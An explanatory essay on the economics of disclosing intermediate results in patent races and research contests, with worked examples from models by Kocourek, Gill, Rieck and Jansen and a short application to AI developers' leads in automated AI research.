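# Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Results in Research Races, Applied to AI Developers

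## Research races, intermediate results and the choice to reveal them

A research race is a competition in which the first firm to finish a set of research stages takes the prize, which can be a patent, a contract or a few years of monopoly in a new market. In most races, a firm that has solved part of the problem has to decide whether to reveal its progress before finishing. Economists call disclosure strategic when the firm considers how rivals, investors or patent examiners will react. Companies that build advanced AI now face a version of this choice. They use their own AI systems to speed up their research, and a company that is ahead in this can publicize its lead or hide it.

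The telephone is the usual example of a race. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for a patent on the same day. Bell won the patent and built a company on it, and few people remember Gray, as IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) recounts.

In a research contest, the prize goes to the best result rather than the first. An architect who enters a design competition gains nothing by finishing a month early. Many industries fall somewhere between a race and a contest. *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* (Gill, 2004) models a market in which two firms can both sell a product, and each earns more if its own product is good and if the other firm has dropped out. Helping a rival in this market is harmful because it improves the rival's product, whereas in a race it may let the rival finish first.

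### Two firms, two breakthroughs

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a race simple enough to serve as a running example. Firms A and B compete for the same patent, and each needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. The first firm to make both wins the patent, and the loser gets nothing for the research it paid for.

At every moment, each firm chooses how hard to work. Kocourek measures effort by the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a firm makes its next breakthrough, given that it has not made it yet. A hazard rate of 0.5 a year means roughly a 1% chance in any given week and an average wait of two years. The running cost of effort is ½αe², where e is the hazard rate and α is a constant, so a firm that doubles its hazard rate pays four times as much for each month of work. Firms make no progress between breakthroughs, so one that has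 searched for three years without success is no closer to its next breakthrough than one that has just started. This is hardly realistic, but it means that the state of the race depends only on how many breakthroughs each firm has made.

Suppose two firms, A and B, each need two breakthroughs to win. Each makes its first at a rate of 0.5 a year and its second at a rate of 1 a year, because the prize is then close enough to be worth more effort. (These numbers are illustrative, not Kocourek's.) At the start, each firm has a 50% chance of winning. Once A makes its first breakthrough, the probability that it makes its second before B makes its first is 1/(1 + 0.5), or two in three. If B makes its first breakthrough before A makes its second, the firms are level and each again has a 50% chance. A's first breakthrough therefore raises its chance of winning from 50% to 2/3 + (1/3 × 1/2), or about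 83%.

At this point, A holds an intermediate result, which is progress that brings a firm closer to the prize without winning it. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) give as examples mRNA technology before the COVID-19 vaccines, advances in battery chemistry that contribute to electric cars, and software tools that make the later stages of a product quicker to build.

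A's result is also private information. B can see only that A has not yet patented. This is common, since firms tend to favor secrecy. Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, cite surveys in which firms rank secrecy at or near the top of their methods for protecting inventions and report using it more widely than patents.

### Ways to reveal a result

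If A wants B to know its intermediate result, it can file for a patent, but this is slow because the US patent office publishes most applications only after eighteen months. It can publish a paper in an in-house research journal or in a commercial service such as *Research Disclosure*, which charged $120 a page when Gill wrote. It can also demonstrate a prototype at a trade show, put out a press release, or brief selected people in private. For example, the AI developer Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, a private version of its risk report and other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

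These routes differ in how much they give away. A firm can reveal only the existence of a result, or it can also reveal the content, which shows rivals how the result was achieved. In May 2015 ProPhotonix, a maker of LED lighting systems, announced in a press release that it had filed for a patent on a new heat sink. Competitors learned that the invention existed well before the patent office would publish the details. Angenendt and Ganglmair base their model on such announcements, which they describe with a borrowed phrase as revealing the "What?" without the "How?".

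A firm can also disclose information gradually. One of Gill's examples is Boeing, which in January 2003 announced little about its planned airliner beyond its development designation, the 7E7. By June it had named the graphite and epoxy composite from which it would make most of the structure.

Economists make very different assumptions about the knowledge spillover, which is the part of a disclosed result that a rival can use in its own research. These differences explain much of the disagreement between models of disclosure. Kocourek sets the spillover at zero, so A can prove it has the first breakthrough without bringing B any closer to it. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, assume a complete spillover, so once a firm discloses its solution to the first stage, both firms start the second stage together. Gill lets the spillover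 vary, so a follower whose own result is worse than the leader's can close anywhere from none to all of the gap.

B also has to believe the announcement. If a firm without a breakthrough could make the same announcement as a firm with one, B would have little reason to react to either. A disclosure is verifiable if others can check it, so a firm without the result cannot make it. Kocourek gives three examples in which the proof reveals almost none of the underlying knowledge. A drug company can publish the results of audited randomised trials without describing the drug. Samsung released a video of its folding smartphone at work. SpaceX launches rockets in public, where anyone can see what they do without learning how the company builds them.

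Gill points out that the size of the spillover depends partly on how much detail a firm must release to convince its rivals. For example, a mathematician who says she has proved half of a theorem may have to show that half of the proof to be believed.

### What a rival learns from silence

If A's policy is never to reveal anything, B still forms an opinion about A's progress. B knows that A starts with no breakthrough, and as months go by, it becomes more likely that A has made its first. But a firm with one breakthrough might also have made the second and patented by now, so the absence of a patent slows the rise in B's estimate. Let p be B's estimate of the chance that A has its first breakthrough, and let e₀ and e₁ be A's hazard rates before and after that breakthrough. Kocourek shows by Bayes' rule that p grows at the rate (1 − p)(e₀ − p·e₁). With constant rates, growth stops when p reaches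 e₀/e₁. In the running example, B's estimate is about 28% after one year and 39% after two, and it never passes 50%.

Now suppose instead that A's policy is to reveal any breakthrough immediately. As long as A is silent, B concludes that A has no breakthrough, and B's estimate stays at zero. B observes the same silence in both cases but draws opposite conclusions because it expects A to follow a different policy in each.

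So B needs some way to know which policy A is following, and we can use the concept of equilibrium to work this out. An equilibrium with private information consists of a plan for each firm and each firm's beliefs about the other. Each plan must be the best the firm can do, given its beliefs and the other firm's plan, and the beliefs must be those a sensible observer would infer from the plans. If B takes silence to mean that A has nothing, A may profit from keeping a breakthrough secret. In that case, B's belief is wrong and "always reveal at once" is not an equilibrium.

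In Song and Zhao's model of a research race, the firms do not know whether the first stage can be solved, and each pays to keep trying. The model has one symmetric equilibrium (one in which both firms follow the same plan), with three phases. A firm that succeeds early discloses its solution. A firm that succeeds later hides it, hoping that its rival will soon give up. A firm that has still not succeeded by a certain date quits. A rival's silence therefore means failure in the first phase, but in the second it could mean either failure or a hidden solution. In both phases, silence makes a firm that is still searching more doubtful that the problem can be solved.

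In Gill's model, the follower knows that the leader has reached an intermediate result, but not how good the result is. If the leader discloses nothing, the follower has to judge whether the leader is continuing in secret or has abandoned the project.

A firm can prove that it has a breakthrough but, as Kocourek notes, it has no credible way to prove that it does not. It therefore cannot easily correct a false impression that it has one.

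### Leads in automated AI research

The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 defines AI R&D automation as the growing delegation of research work to AI systems. The systems write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This could create a feedback loop in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next, still better ones. People often call the end point, at which the process needs no human intervention, recursive self-improvement. AISI notes that how far and how fast AI development will move in that direction is uncertain. Experts disagreed about this at a July 2025 workshop on the question, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026).

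A research automation lead is an advantage in research speed that a developer gains when its AI systems do more or better research work than its rivals' systems. In the terms of the running example, it is an intermediate result that raises the hazard rate of the remaining breakthroughs.

A developer with such a lead could reveal at least four things. The first is that the lead exists. The second is its size, for instance that research now moves at twice its former pace. The third is the method, which is content in the strict sense and covers how the company trains its research agents, divides work among them and checks what they produce. The fourth is the model behind the lead, which the developer can name, demonstrate or sell access to. If it sells access, rivals can use the model in their own research without learning how to build one.

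Verifying any of this is harder than auditing a drug trial, because an outsider has to judge how fast the research would have gone without the AI, and most of the evidence is in the company's internal records. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusual access to such records but still found that much of the evidence it could not publish was open to several plausible interpretations. Anthropic allowed METR to publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence behind them, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This roughly matches the distinction between revealing that a result exists and revealing its content, though the company deciding what to reveal had its own interests at stake.

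The four facts can also leak through announcements about something else. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a laboratory that publishes verified evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. The warning does not mention the laboratory's research progress, but dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so a competitor can reasonably suspect that the laboratory is ahead.

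### What the firm gains and what it loses

In the earlier example, firm A has one breakthrough and an 83% chance of winning. Suppose it proves to B that it has the breakthrough without revealing its content. If B is discouraged and halves its effort, A's chance rises to 90%. If B is alarmed and doubles its effort until it catches up, A's chance falls to 75%. If the content also gets out, B catches up immediately and A's chance returns to 50%.

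A's disclosure also reaches investors, who may fund a firm that can show progress, and patent examiners, who may refuse B a patent because of what A has published. The intermediate result can also be valuable in itself. In Song and Zhao's model, the first firm to disclose collects a reward for the first stage, while a firm that withholds its solution risks having to share that reward with a rival that finds the same solution.

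A firm deciding whether to reveal its progress must weigh what it gains if others learn of it against what it loses. A has to decide without knowing how far B has got. If A stays silent today, it can still disclose next month, but it cannot take an announcement back.

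## Discouraging a rival by showing that one is ahead

If firm A can prove that it has made its first breakthrough without revealing how, disclosure helps or hurts A only by changing how hard firm B works.

### From dropping out to slowing down

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh trace models of multi-stage patent races to a 1983 paper by Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, *Preemption, leapfrogging and competition in patent races*. In the earliest models, a firm that fell behind had almost no chance of winning. If research is predictable and both firms can observe each other's progress, a firm that is slightly behind can work out that it will lose however much it spends. It gives up immediately, and the leader no longer needs to hurry. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only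 firm in the race, and that competition affects its behavior only in the first stage, if at all.

Real research depends partly on luck, so a follower that might get lucky has a reason to continue. Without luck, proof of even a tiny lead would end the race. Two papers from 1987 account for luck. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds much the same in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research than the follower and both do more if the follower catches up. Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for the drop in a follower's effort when it learns that a rival is ahead.

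Kocourek's model shows why a leader whose progress is hidden would not always want to disclose it, even if it could do so without revealing anything else.

### A race in which both firms can see the score

Kocourek starts with a race in which each firm always knows how many breakthroughs the other has made. The firms choose their hazard rates, which we took as given in the running example, so we can work out how B would react to news about A.

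Let V be the value of a firm's current position, which is the prize money it can expect to win minus the research costs it can expect to pay. Let V⁺ be the value of its position after its own next breakthrough, and V⁻ the value after its rival's. A firm working at hazard rate e gains V⁺ − V at that rate and pays ½αe² for the effort. It should keep raising its effort until the gain from a little more, V⁺ − V, equals the extra cost, αe. Its best effort is therefore

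e = (V⁺ − V)/α.

A firm works hard when its next breakthrough would greatly improve its position. Being close to the prize does not make it work hard if its position is already nearly as valuable as winning.

At this effort, research brings in αe² and costs half of that, leaving a net gain of ½αe². The value of the position stays constant between breakthroughs, so the net gain has to cover exactly two losses. One is the risk that the rival, working at hazard rate f, makes its own breakthrough. The other is the cost of waiting for the prize, at discount rate r:

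½αe² = f(V − V⁻) + rV.

Each position in the race has an equation of this kind, and we can solve them by working backwards from the finish. We assume a prize of 1, α = 1 and no discounting. When each firm has one breakthrough, the next breakthrough wins the race, so V⁺ is 1, V⁻ is 0, and each firm's effort is 1 − V. The equation becomes ½(1 − V)² = (1 − V)V, which gives V = 1/3 and an effort of 2/3. We then solve for the two positions in which one firm leads, and finally for the start.

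| Own breakthroughs | Rival's breakthroughs | Value of the position | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A firm with no breakthroughs slows its research from 0.36 to 0.25 when its rival makes one. It could still catch up with a breakthrough of its own, but it would then be in an expensive race between equals, where its position would be worth only 0.33. At the start of the race, the same breakthrough would have given it a lead worth 0.62.

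The leader does not work especially hard either. Its position is already worth 0.62, so winning would add only 0.38. If the follower catches up, the leader's position loses almost half its value and its effort rises to 0.67. When two firms are level with one breakthrough each, their combined research spending from then on averages a third of the prize.

### What disclosure does to B's effort

We now return to the case where A and B cannot see each other's progress. A has made its first breakthrough and has to decide whether to prove it to B. For simplicity, we assume that B will believe A has no breakthrough unless A discloses one.

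If B has no breakthrough, A's news cuts its effort from 0.36 to 0.25. If B already has one, it thought it was ahead, and learning that the firms are level raises its effort from 0.38 to 0.67. This rise is more than two and a half times as large as the fall, so B's expected effort falls only if the chance that it already has the breakthrough is below about 27%.

Even this is too favorable to disclosure, because it includes only B's effort on the day of the announcement. Suppose B definitely has no breakthrough and slows down when A discloses. At the efforts in the table, B still has a 40% chance of making its first breakthrough before A finishes. B would then work at 0.67, compared with 0.38 if A had kept quiet. Assume for simplicity that A can see B's progress. Over the whole race, A's position is worth 0.621 if it discloses and 0.625 if it lets B keep thinking A has no breakthrough. A would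 therefore lose slightly by disclosing, even though the news discourages B at first.

Discounting can reverse this. With a discount rate of 0.2 and everything else the same, A's position is worth 0.471 if it discloses and 0.465 if it stays silent. A works harder because it now wants to finish soon, while a discouraged B works about as hard as before. B's chance of catching up before A finishes falls to 31%, so A benefits more from B's discouragement and is hurt less by B's later alarm.

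### Reveal, stay silent or wait

In Kocourek's full model, B knows that a silent A may already have made a breakthrough, and each firm comes to suspect this of the other more strongly over time. A firm still looking for its first breakthrough becomes more pessimistic and gradually slows down, so B may become discouraged even if A never discloses anything. Once a firm finds a breakthrough, its effort jumps, then keeps rising as it worries more that its rival has one too.

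If A discloses, B knows where A stands, but A still doesn't know where B stands. As time passes without a patent from either firm, A thinks it more likely that B has caught up, and works harder. B learns nothing more about A's position, but its effort changes too, because it knows that A is becoming more worried and working harder. If B has no breakthrough, this discourages it further.

If B does make the breakthrough, it keeps the result secret. Kocourek shows that a firm never reveals after its rival has done so, since telling a leader that its lead has gone would only make it work harder. B knows that the two are level and works harder than A, which still thinks it may be ahead. B is then in a better position than A, because A disclosed its result first and will never get the same information from B.

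Disclosure therefore discourages B while B has no breakthrough, but it spurs B on once B has one, and it leaves A less well informed than B. Whether A gains from disclosing depends on a single measure of how difficult the research is, αr/v, where v is the value of the patent. Research is more difficult in this sense when effort is more expensive, the patent is less valuable or the firms are more impatient.

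If αr/v is below about 0.11, neither firm ever reveals a breakthrough, because the research is easy enough that a discouraged rival would probably catch up soon anyway. If it is above about 0.17, the first firm to make a breakthrough reveals it at once, because its rival is likely to stay behind for a long time. To help interpret these thresholds, Kocourek considers a firm with no competitors that is two breakthroughs away from a patent. If that firm could expect to keep more than 34.8% of the patent's value after paying for its research, two firms racing for the same patent would stay silent. If it could expect to keep less than 26.3%, the first of the two to make a breakthrough would reveal it immediately.

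Between the thresholds, the firms play what economists call a war of attrition, a waiting game in which each side hopes the other will give in first. If neither firm ever revealed its breakthroughs, each would want to start, but if both always did, each would want to keep its own progress secret and let the other go first. In equilibrium, a firm that makes a breakthrough reveals it with a probability that falls over time and reaches zero at a certain date, after which neither firm reveals anything.

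An arrangement in which only one firm reveals its breakthroughs is unstable. Suppose everyone expects A to reveal a breakthrough at once and B never to reveal one. As long as A is silent, B knows that A has nothing, while A has to allow for the possibility that B has a hidden breakthrough. When A makes its own breakthrough, it is therefore more likely than B would be to face a successful rival, so it has less reason to reveal than B would, even though A is the firm expected to do so.

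This argument assumes that the two firms are alike. In one of Kocourek's examples with unequal costs, effort is twice as expensive for firm A as for firm B. Until a certain date, B reveals any breakthrough at once, while A never reveals one. This makes sense because B can expect its competitor to be slow and A can't. A firm already thought to be probably ahead is also more willing to reveal.

Kocourek proves that the race without disclosure has only one symmetric equilibrium, but finds the thresholds for disclosure numerically. The same three kinds of behavior appear when the two stages differ in difficulty or when costs rise faster or slower with effort. The exact figures of 0.11 and 0.17 shouldn't be taken too seriously.

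A 2026 version of the paper, written with Kováč, keeps the title and the central question. According to Ding, this version shows when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing its research.

### Why the firms prefer to choose for themselves

A regulator could require both firms to announce every breakthrough, or could prohibit announcements. Kocourek compares what each firm can expect, at the start of the race, to earn under these rules and under free choice. Free choice is always better for the firms than compulsory disclosure. It is at least as good for them as compulsory secrecy, and better when the research is difficult enough that they want to disclose.

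Compulsory disclosure is worse than voluntary disclosure because it forces the follower to announce that it has caught up. The leader then learns that it has a close rival, and the most expensive phase of the race begins. A follower that is free to choose never makes this announcement. The leader's earlier announcement that it is ahead is often useful to both firms, because the follower then spends less on a race that it will probably lose. Compulsory secrecy prevents both announcements.

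However, letting the firms choose what to disclose does not always produce the best outcome for them. When αr/v is above about 0.03, they would earn more under a rule that only the first breakthrough must be announced than under complete secrecy. Yet when free to choose, they reveal nothing until αr/v reaches 0.11. Between these two values, each firm would be better off if both had a policy of revealing the first breakthrough, but the firm that has the breakthrough prefers to keep it secret. Kocourek suggests encouraging disclosure in such cases.

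These differences are small. In the comparison that Kocourek plots, the rules raise or lower a firm's expected payoff by roughly half a percent. The differences also concern only the firms' payoffs. A public that wants the invention soon may prefer two worried firms working as hard as they can to one confident leader and a discouraged follower.

### When the best result wins

In a research contest, unlike in a race, the quality of the leader's result matters. *Information Disclosure in Innovation Contests* (Rieck, 2010) studies two firms that can each make up to two attempts at an innovation. Each attempt costs a fixed amount c and produces a result of random quality. The firm with the best single result wins a prize p.

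Suppose the rules require both firms to publish their results after the first attempt, and each attempt costs 8% of the prize. The follower will try again only if its chance of beating the leader's result is at least 8%. If the leader's result is better than 92% of the results an attempt could produce, the follower gives up, and the leader can stop as well.

The leader gains less than the follower from a second attempt, because it helps the leader only if the follower beats the leader's first result and the leader then beats the follower's new one. If the leader's first result is at the 80th percentile, the follower has a 20% chance of beating it. The chance that both firms beat it and the leader's new result is the better one is only 2%, so the leader stops and the follower continues. If the first result is below the 60th percentile, both firms try again. In general, the upper threshold,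 below which the follower tries again, is the 1 − c/p quantile of the distribution of results. The lower threshold, below which the leader also tries again, is the 1 − √(2c/p) quantile.

In the middle range, the leader rests while the follower works, whereas in the 1987 races the leader worked harder than the follower. Proof that one is ahead makes a rival give up in this kind of contest only if the result is excellent. If the result is merely decent, the rival learns what it has to beat and keeps working.

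Rieck also finds that firms make fewer attempts in total, and so earn higher profits, when they have to publish their results than when results stay secret. If the prize is large relative to the cost of an attempt, publication leaves the sponsor worse off, because the best result tends to be worse when there are fewer attempts. If the firms can choose, both disclose, whether they commit to a policy in advance or decide after seeing their own first result.

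This is very different from Kocourek's race, in which at most one firm ever reveals, partly because a firm in Rieck's contest has only one attempt left. Bad news can persuade the firm to use that attempt, but the firm cannot respond with years of greater effort. Much of the effect of disclosure in this setting is to save both firms from paying for attempts that are unlikely to change the winner.

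In the main version of the contest, each attempt is unrelated to the last. Rieck also considers a version in which a second attempt improves on the first. The follower then has something to build on and is more likely to continue, so the leader needs a better result to make it stop. Both firms are still willing to disclose.

### Where the argument can fail

The case for disclosure assumes that B wants to slow down when it is behind, believes A, and learns nothing it can use from what A discloses.

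B will slow down only if doing so saves it money. In Kocourek's race it always does, because B pays for its effort as it goes and can cut it at any time. A firm that has already paid for its laboratories and signed long contracts with its staff would save much less. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers that would save nothing by slowing down, because developing faster costs them nothing. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does, and the race has no end at which the loser gets nothing. The paper describes an equilibrium in which a firm that gets far enough ahead pauses to let safety research catch up. The follower always works at full speed, so telling it that it is behind would not slow it down.

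Even if effort is expensive, the follower's reaction depends on how its costs rise with effort. Grossman and Shapiro allow for a wider range of cost curves than Kocourek does. In their model, the follower always works less hard than the leader, but it may work harder than it did at the start, when the two were level. The comparison with the start matters more for disclosure, because A wants to know how the news will change B's effort.

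The follower also has to decide whether the race is still worth winning. A lead is contestable if the follower can still overcome it by speeding up. Ding assumes that moving early is worth more to a firm when its rival has a contestable lead than when the rival has made little progress, so news of such a lead encourages pursuit. If the lead is insurmountable, moving early is worth less, and news of the lead discourages the firm. In Kocourek's race, a firm that is one breakthrough behind slows down even though it still has about a 20% chance of winning, because catching up would only bring it level. A firm that could overtake its rival with one big investment might well speed up instead.

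*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers's 1987 model and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. This suggests that a small lead may be a weak deterrent. Evidence from actual research projects is needed to determine whether real companies slow down when a rival is ahead.

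B also has to believe A, and a firm with no breakthrough has a motive to lie. At the start of the race, claiming a breakthrough would cut its rival's effort from 0.36 to 0.25 if the rival believed it. An independent scorekeeper can solve this problem, though few firms in a patent race have one. Rieck's example is the Netflix Prize, in which Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict its customers' tastes in films. Contestants could measure their algorithm's accuracy only by submitting it to the contest's website, which published each contestant's best score. Rivals could trust these scores but couldn't learn from them how the algorithms worked.

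The last assumption, that B learns nothing useful, is the one that would hurt A most if it were wrong. In the earlier example with a discount rate of 0.2, where A gains by disclosing to a B that has no breakthrough, A's position is worth 0.465 if A says nothing and 0.471 if A's proof teaches B nothing useful. If the proof reveals the method, B catches up at once and A's position falls to 0.281. A would be risking 0.190 to gain about 0.006, so a 3% chance of a leak is enough to make silence the better choice.

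## Signalling commitment to drive rivals out or keep entrants away

In Kocourek's race, both firms keep working until one wins, so all B can learn from A's disclosure is how far A has got. In practice, firms often abandon projects halfway. A firm with an intermediate result still has to decide whether to fund the rest of the work, and its rivals may not know what it has decided. In Gill's model, when a leader in this position discloses its result, the follower learns that the leader is carrying on. This can help the leader more than giving away the knowledge hurts it.

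### Why disclosure shows commitment

Firm A has finished the research stage and firm B, which started later, has not. Each firm's intermediate result has a quality x between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A firm must pay a development cost c to turn its result into a product. The product's value then lies between x and 1 and averages (1 + x)/2. A firm alone in the market earns the full value of its product. If both firms develop products, each earns a fraction α of its own product's value, so a low α means strong competition.

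A firm that is sure its rival has quit should continue if (1 + x)/2 is at least c, so its result x must be at least 2c − 1. A firm that is sure its rival is continuing can expect only α(1 + x)/2, so it needs a result of at least 2c/α − 1. If c is 0.6 and α is 0.8, the two cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.5. With a result between these cut-offs, B will continue if it thinks A has quit and give up if it thinks A is continuing.

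A would therefore like B to know that it is continuing, but B can see only whether A has disclosed its result, not whether it has paid for development. Disclosure costs a little, and a firm about to quit would gain nothing from it, so if A discloses, B infers that A is continuing.

Publication does not reliably show commitment, because a firm that abandons a project might publish its results anyway, to stop others from patenting them or because its scientists want the credit. If B has seen firms do this, it will not take publication as a sign of commitment.

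The drawback for A is that B can use what A publishes. If B's own result, x_B, is worse than A's result, x_A, B closes a share s of the gap, and its result becomes

x_B + s(x_A − x_B).

If B's result is already as good as A's, B gains nothing from the disclosure.

### Good results and very good ones

Suppose that s is 0.5, so B closes half the gap, and that B takes silence from A to mean A has withdrawn. If A says nothing, B continues with any result above 0.2.

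Now suppose A discloses a result of 0.6. B knows that it will face a competitor, so it stays only if its result is at least 0.5 after learning what it can from A. If B starts at 0.4, it moves up to exactly 0.5 and stays, but if it starts at 0.3, it reaches only 0.45 and leaves. A's disclosure therefore drives B out if B starts between 0.2 and 0.4.

If A discloses a result of 0.9 instead, a follower at 0.1 moves up to 0.5. No follower who would have continued drops out, and followers between 0.1 and 0.2, who would have quit without the disclosure, now stay in. The table shows the consequences for A, excluding the small cost of disclosing.

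| A's result | Chance that B continues if A is silent | Chance that B continues if A discloses | A's expected profit if it continues silently | A's expected profit if it discloses and continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 50% | −0.012 | 0.030 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60% | 0.072 | 0.104 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 0.198 | 0.179 |

With a result of 0.4, A would have to quit if it could not disclose, but disclosure drives out so many competitors that the project becomes worth finishing. With a result of 0.9, A is better off not disclosing. The dividing line is at 0.8, where A's disclosure would raise a follower at 0.2 to exactly 0.5 and so never change B's decision.

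A should therefore hide a very good result, even though it would seem the most intimidating. Once B knows that A is continuing, a better result from A does not deter B further and only gives it more to copy.

The model probably makes disclosure look better than it is. A loses a fifth of its product's value to competition however good B's product is, so helping a follower that would have continued anyway does A no harm. Gill acknowledges that the loss might more realistically depend on how close the two products are, but the mathematics then becomes unmanageable. In most markets a better competitor does more damage, which gives A a further reason to hide its best results.

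### What B should make of silence

In this example, B wrongly assumes that A has quit whenever A is silent. A also stays silent when its result is above 0.8, and in that case it is certainly continuing. A more careful B would allow for this, and A would then have to allow for B's caution.

In equilibrium, A quits if its result is below 1/3, discloses if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and continues in secret if it is above 2/3. When B sees no disclosure, A's result is equally likely to be in the bottom third or the top third, so B puts the chance that A is continuing at 50%. B then keeps 90% of its product's value on average, and it needs a result of at least 1/3 to cover the development cost.

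A has no reason to do anything else at the upper limit. If A disclosed a result of 2/3, a follower at 1/3 would move up to 1/2, which is just enough to continue, so the same followers would stay as if A had disclosed nothing. Disclosing a better result would bring in more followers.

A hides more when the follower, B, is careful. It would disclose a result of 0.7 to a B that takes silence for withdrawal, but it hides the same result from a careful B, because silence alone now drives out followers between 0.2 and 1/3. An A with a result of 0.9 benefits in this way because B suspects that a silent leader might have an excellent result.

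Which results A discloses also depends on the spillover, s. If B could close only a third of the gap, A would disclose every result it meant to develop, however good, and B could correctly infer from silence that A had withdrawn. As s approaches 1, A discloses only results between 1/3 and about 1/2.

Gill notes that the model also applies to academics working on similar papers, who disclose by circulating a working paper. *Best time to publish research revealed* (Wojtas, 2005) reports that Gill faced this decision with the disclosure paper itself. Gill released it before presenting it at a conference because Gill judged the approach too novel for followers to make much use of it.

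### When silence deters as well as disclosure

The results above depend on the strength of competition and the cost of development. Gill divides the possibilities into four cases. We can get an example of each by combining two values of α with two values of c, keeping the spillover at 0.5.

| Competition | Development cost | What A does | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (α = 0.8) | Low (c = 0.3) | Always continues and never discloses | Always continues |
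| Weak (α = 0.8) | High (c = 0.6) | Quits below 1/3, discloses up to 2/3, hides anything better | After silence, continues if its result is above 1/3 |
| Strong (α = 0.4) | Low (c = 0.3) | Always continues and never discloses | Continues if its result is above 1/2 |
| Strong (α = 0.4) | High (c = 0.6) | Quits below 0.2 and discloses anything better | After disclosure, always quits |

When competition is weak and costs are low, B would continue even if it were certain of facing A. No announcement by A could drive B out, so A does not disclose its results.

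If competition is strong and costs are low, A doesn't disclose either, but half the followers leave. Suppose A has the worst possible result, so that its product will be worth 0.5 on average. If B knows that A is continuing, B quits with probability 0.5, so A can expect to earn 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35, which is more than the development cost of 0.3. A will therefore continue with any result, and B can work this out. B would learn nothing new about A's intentions from disclosure, and the disclosed result might help B catch up.

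The prediction depends on B reasoning in this way. When the spillover is small, there are also equilibria in which A always discloses because B would take silence as a sign that A had quit. Gill finds these unconvincing, because A is never silent in them and B's interpretation of silence is arbitrary. But a real follower might be used to an industry in which every serious project gets a press release. It could easily take silence for weakness, and A would then have to issue one too.

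In the last case, with strong competition and high costs, B cannot make money against A even with a perfect result, so A can disclose everything without any risk that B will use it to stay in the market. In a second equilibrium, A never discloses. B knows that A continues with any result above 0.2, so the chance that a silent A is continuing is 80%, which is enough to keep B out.

When costs are high, stronger competition makes A more willing to continue. A needs a result of at least 1/3 to continue when α is 0.8, but only 0.2 when α is 0.4. Stronger competition makes sharing the market less profitable for both firms, which could discourage A but also makes B easier to deter.

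In the 2008 published version of the paper, Gill stresses that a leader with low development costs can deter its rival just as well by saying nothing. That version also considers patent policy. If we read α as each firm's chance of winning a single patent when both finish, it is at most one half. By granting contested patents more or less often, a patent office changes α and therefore how many followers give up, which affects how much research the two firms duplicate.

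### When the rival stays but produces less

Firm A can benefit from disclosure even if firm B stays in the market. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (Jansen, 2005) models two firms that both stay and choose how much to produce. A may have found a cheaper way to make the product. If B learns of it, B expects A to produce more and push down the price, so B plans to produce less. But disclosure also lets B copy a share κ of the cost reduction.

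In this model, B's output falls by a third of a unit for each unit fall in A's cost, and rises by two thirds of a unit for each unit fall in its own. If B can copy a fraction κ of A's cost reduction, the two effects cancel when κ is 1/2. If B would otherwise assume that A had found nothing, disclosure reduces B's output when κ is below 1/2, so A gains from disclosing.

As in Gill's model, what B would otherwise assume makes a difference. Let q be the probability that B gives to a silent A having the cheaper process. Jansen shows that A should disclose if

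κ < ½(1 − q).

The more B already suspects that A has found the cheaper process, the less A gains by confirming it. Suppose that 60% of firms in A's position have found the process. If B can copy less than 20% of the cost reduction, a firm that has found the process always discloses it. If B can copy more than 50%, the firm always hides it. Between these values, either policy can persist because A does best by doing what B expects. If B expects disclosure, it takes silence as a sign that A has not found the process, so A discloses. If B expects secrecy, it learns nothing from silence, so A can stay silent. A is better off under secrecy, while B is better off under disclosure.

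If A finds nothing, it never discloses this. But when successful firms disclose, A's silence reveals that it has found nothing, which hurts it. A successful firm ignores this harm when deciding whether to disclose. If A had to choose a policy before knowing whether its research would succeed, it would consider both outcomes and choose secrecy at some spillover levels where a successful firm would disclose. Jansen argues that competition authorities should often forbid firms to commit to such policies in advance, for example through a trade association, because consumers gain when cheaper methods spread.

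The size of the discovery doesn't affect whether A discloses it in this model, because a bigger cost reduction discourages B more and helps B more, in the same proportion. In Gill's model, A keeps very good results secret because disclosing them can lift B over the threshold for continuing, but there is no such threshold here. So the advice to hide one's best results applies mainly when the rival is close to giving up. In an earlier model by Jansen, which Gill describes, a firm with low investment costs similarly reveals them to make its rival invest less, provided that the rival cannot learn much from it.

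### Entrants and early announcements

An entrant is easier to deter than a follower because it has not yet paid for any research. If we add an entrant to the example with weak competition and high costs, it must pay for the research stage before it can decide about development. Not counting that payment, it expects to earn 0.16 from the project if it thinks A has quit, but only 0.08 if A has disclosed a result of 0.9, even though it can use A's work. Disclosure therefore keeps out any entrant whose research would cost between 0.08 and 0.16. The same disclosure would have encouraged a follower that had already finished its research.

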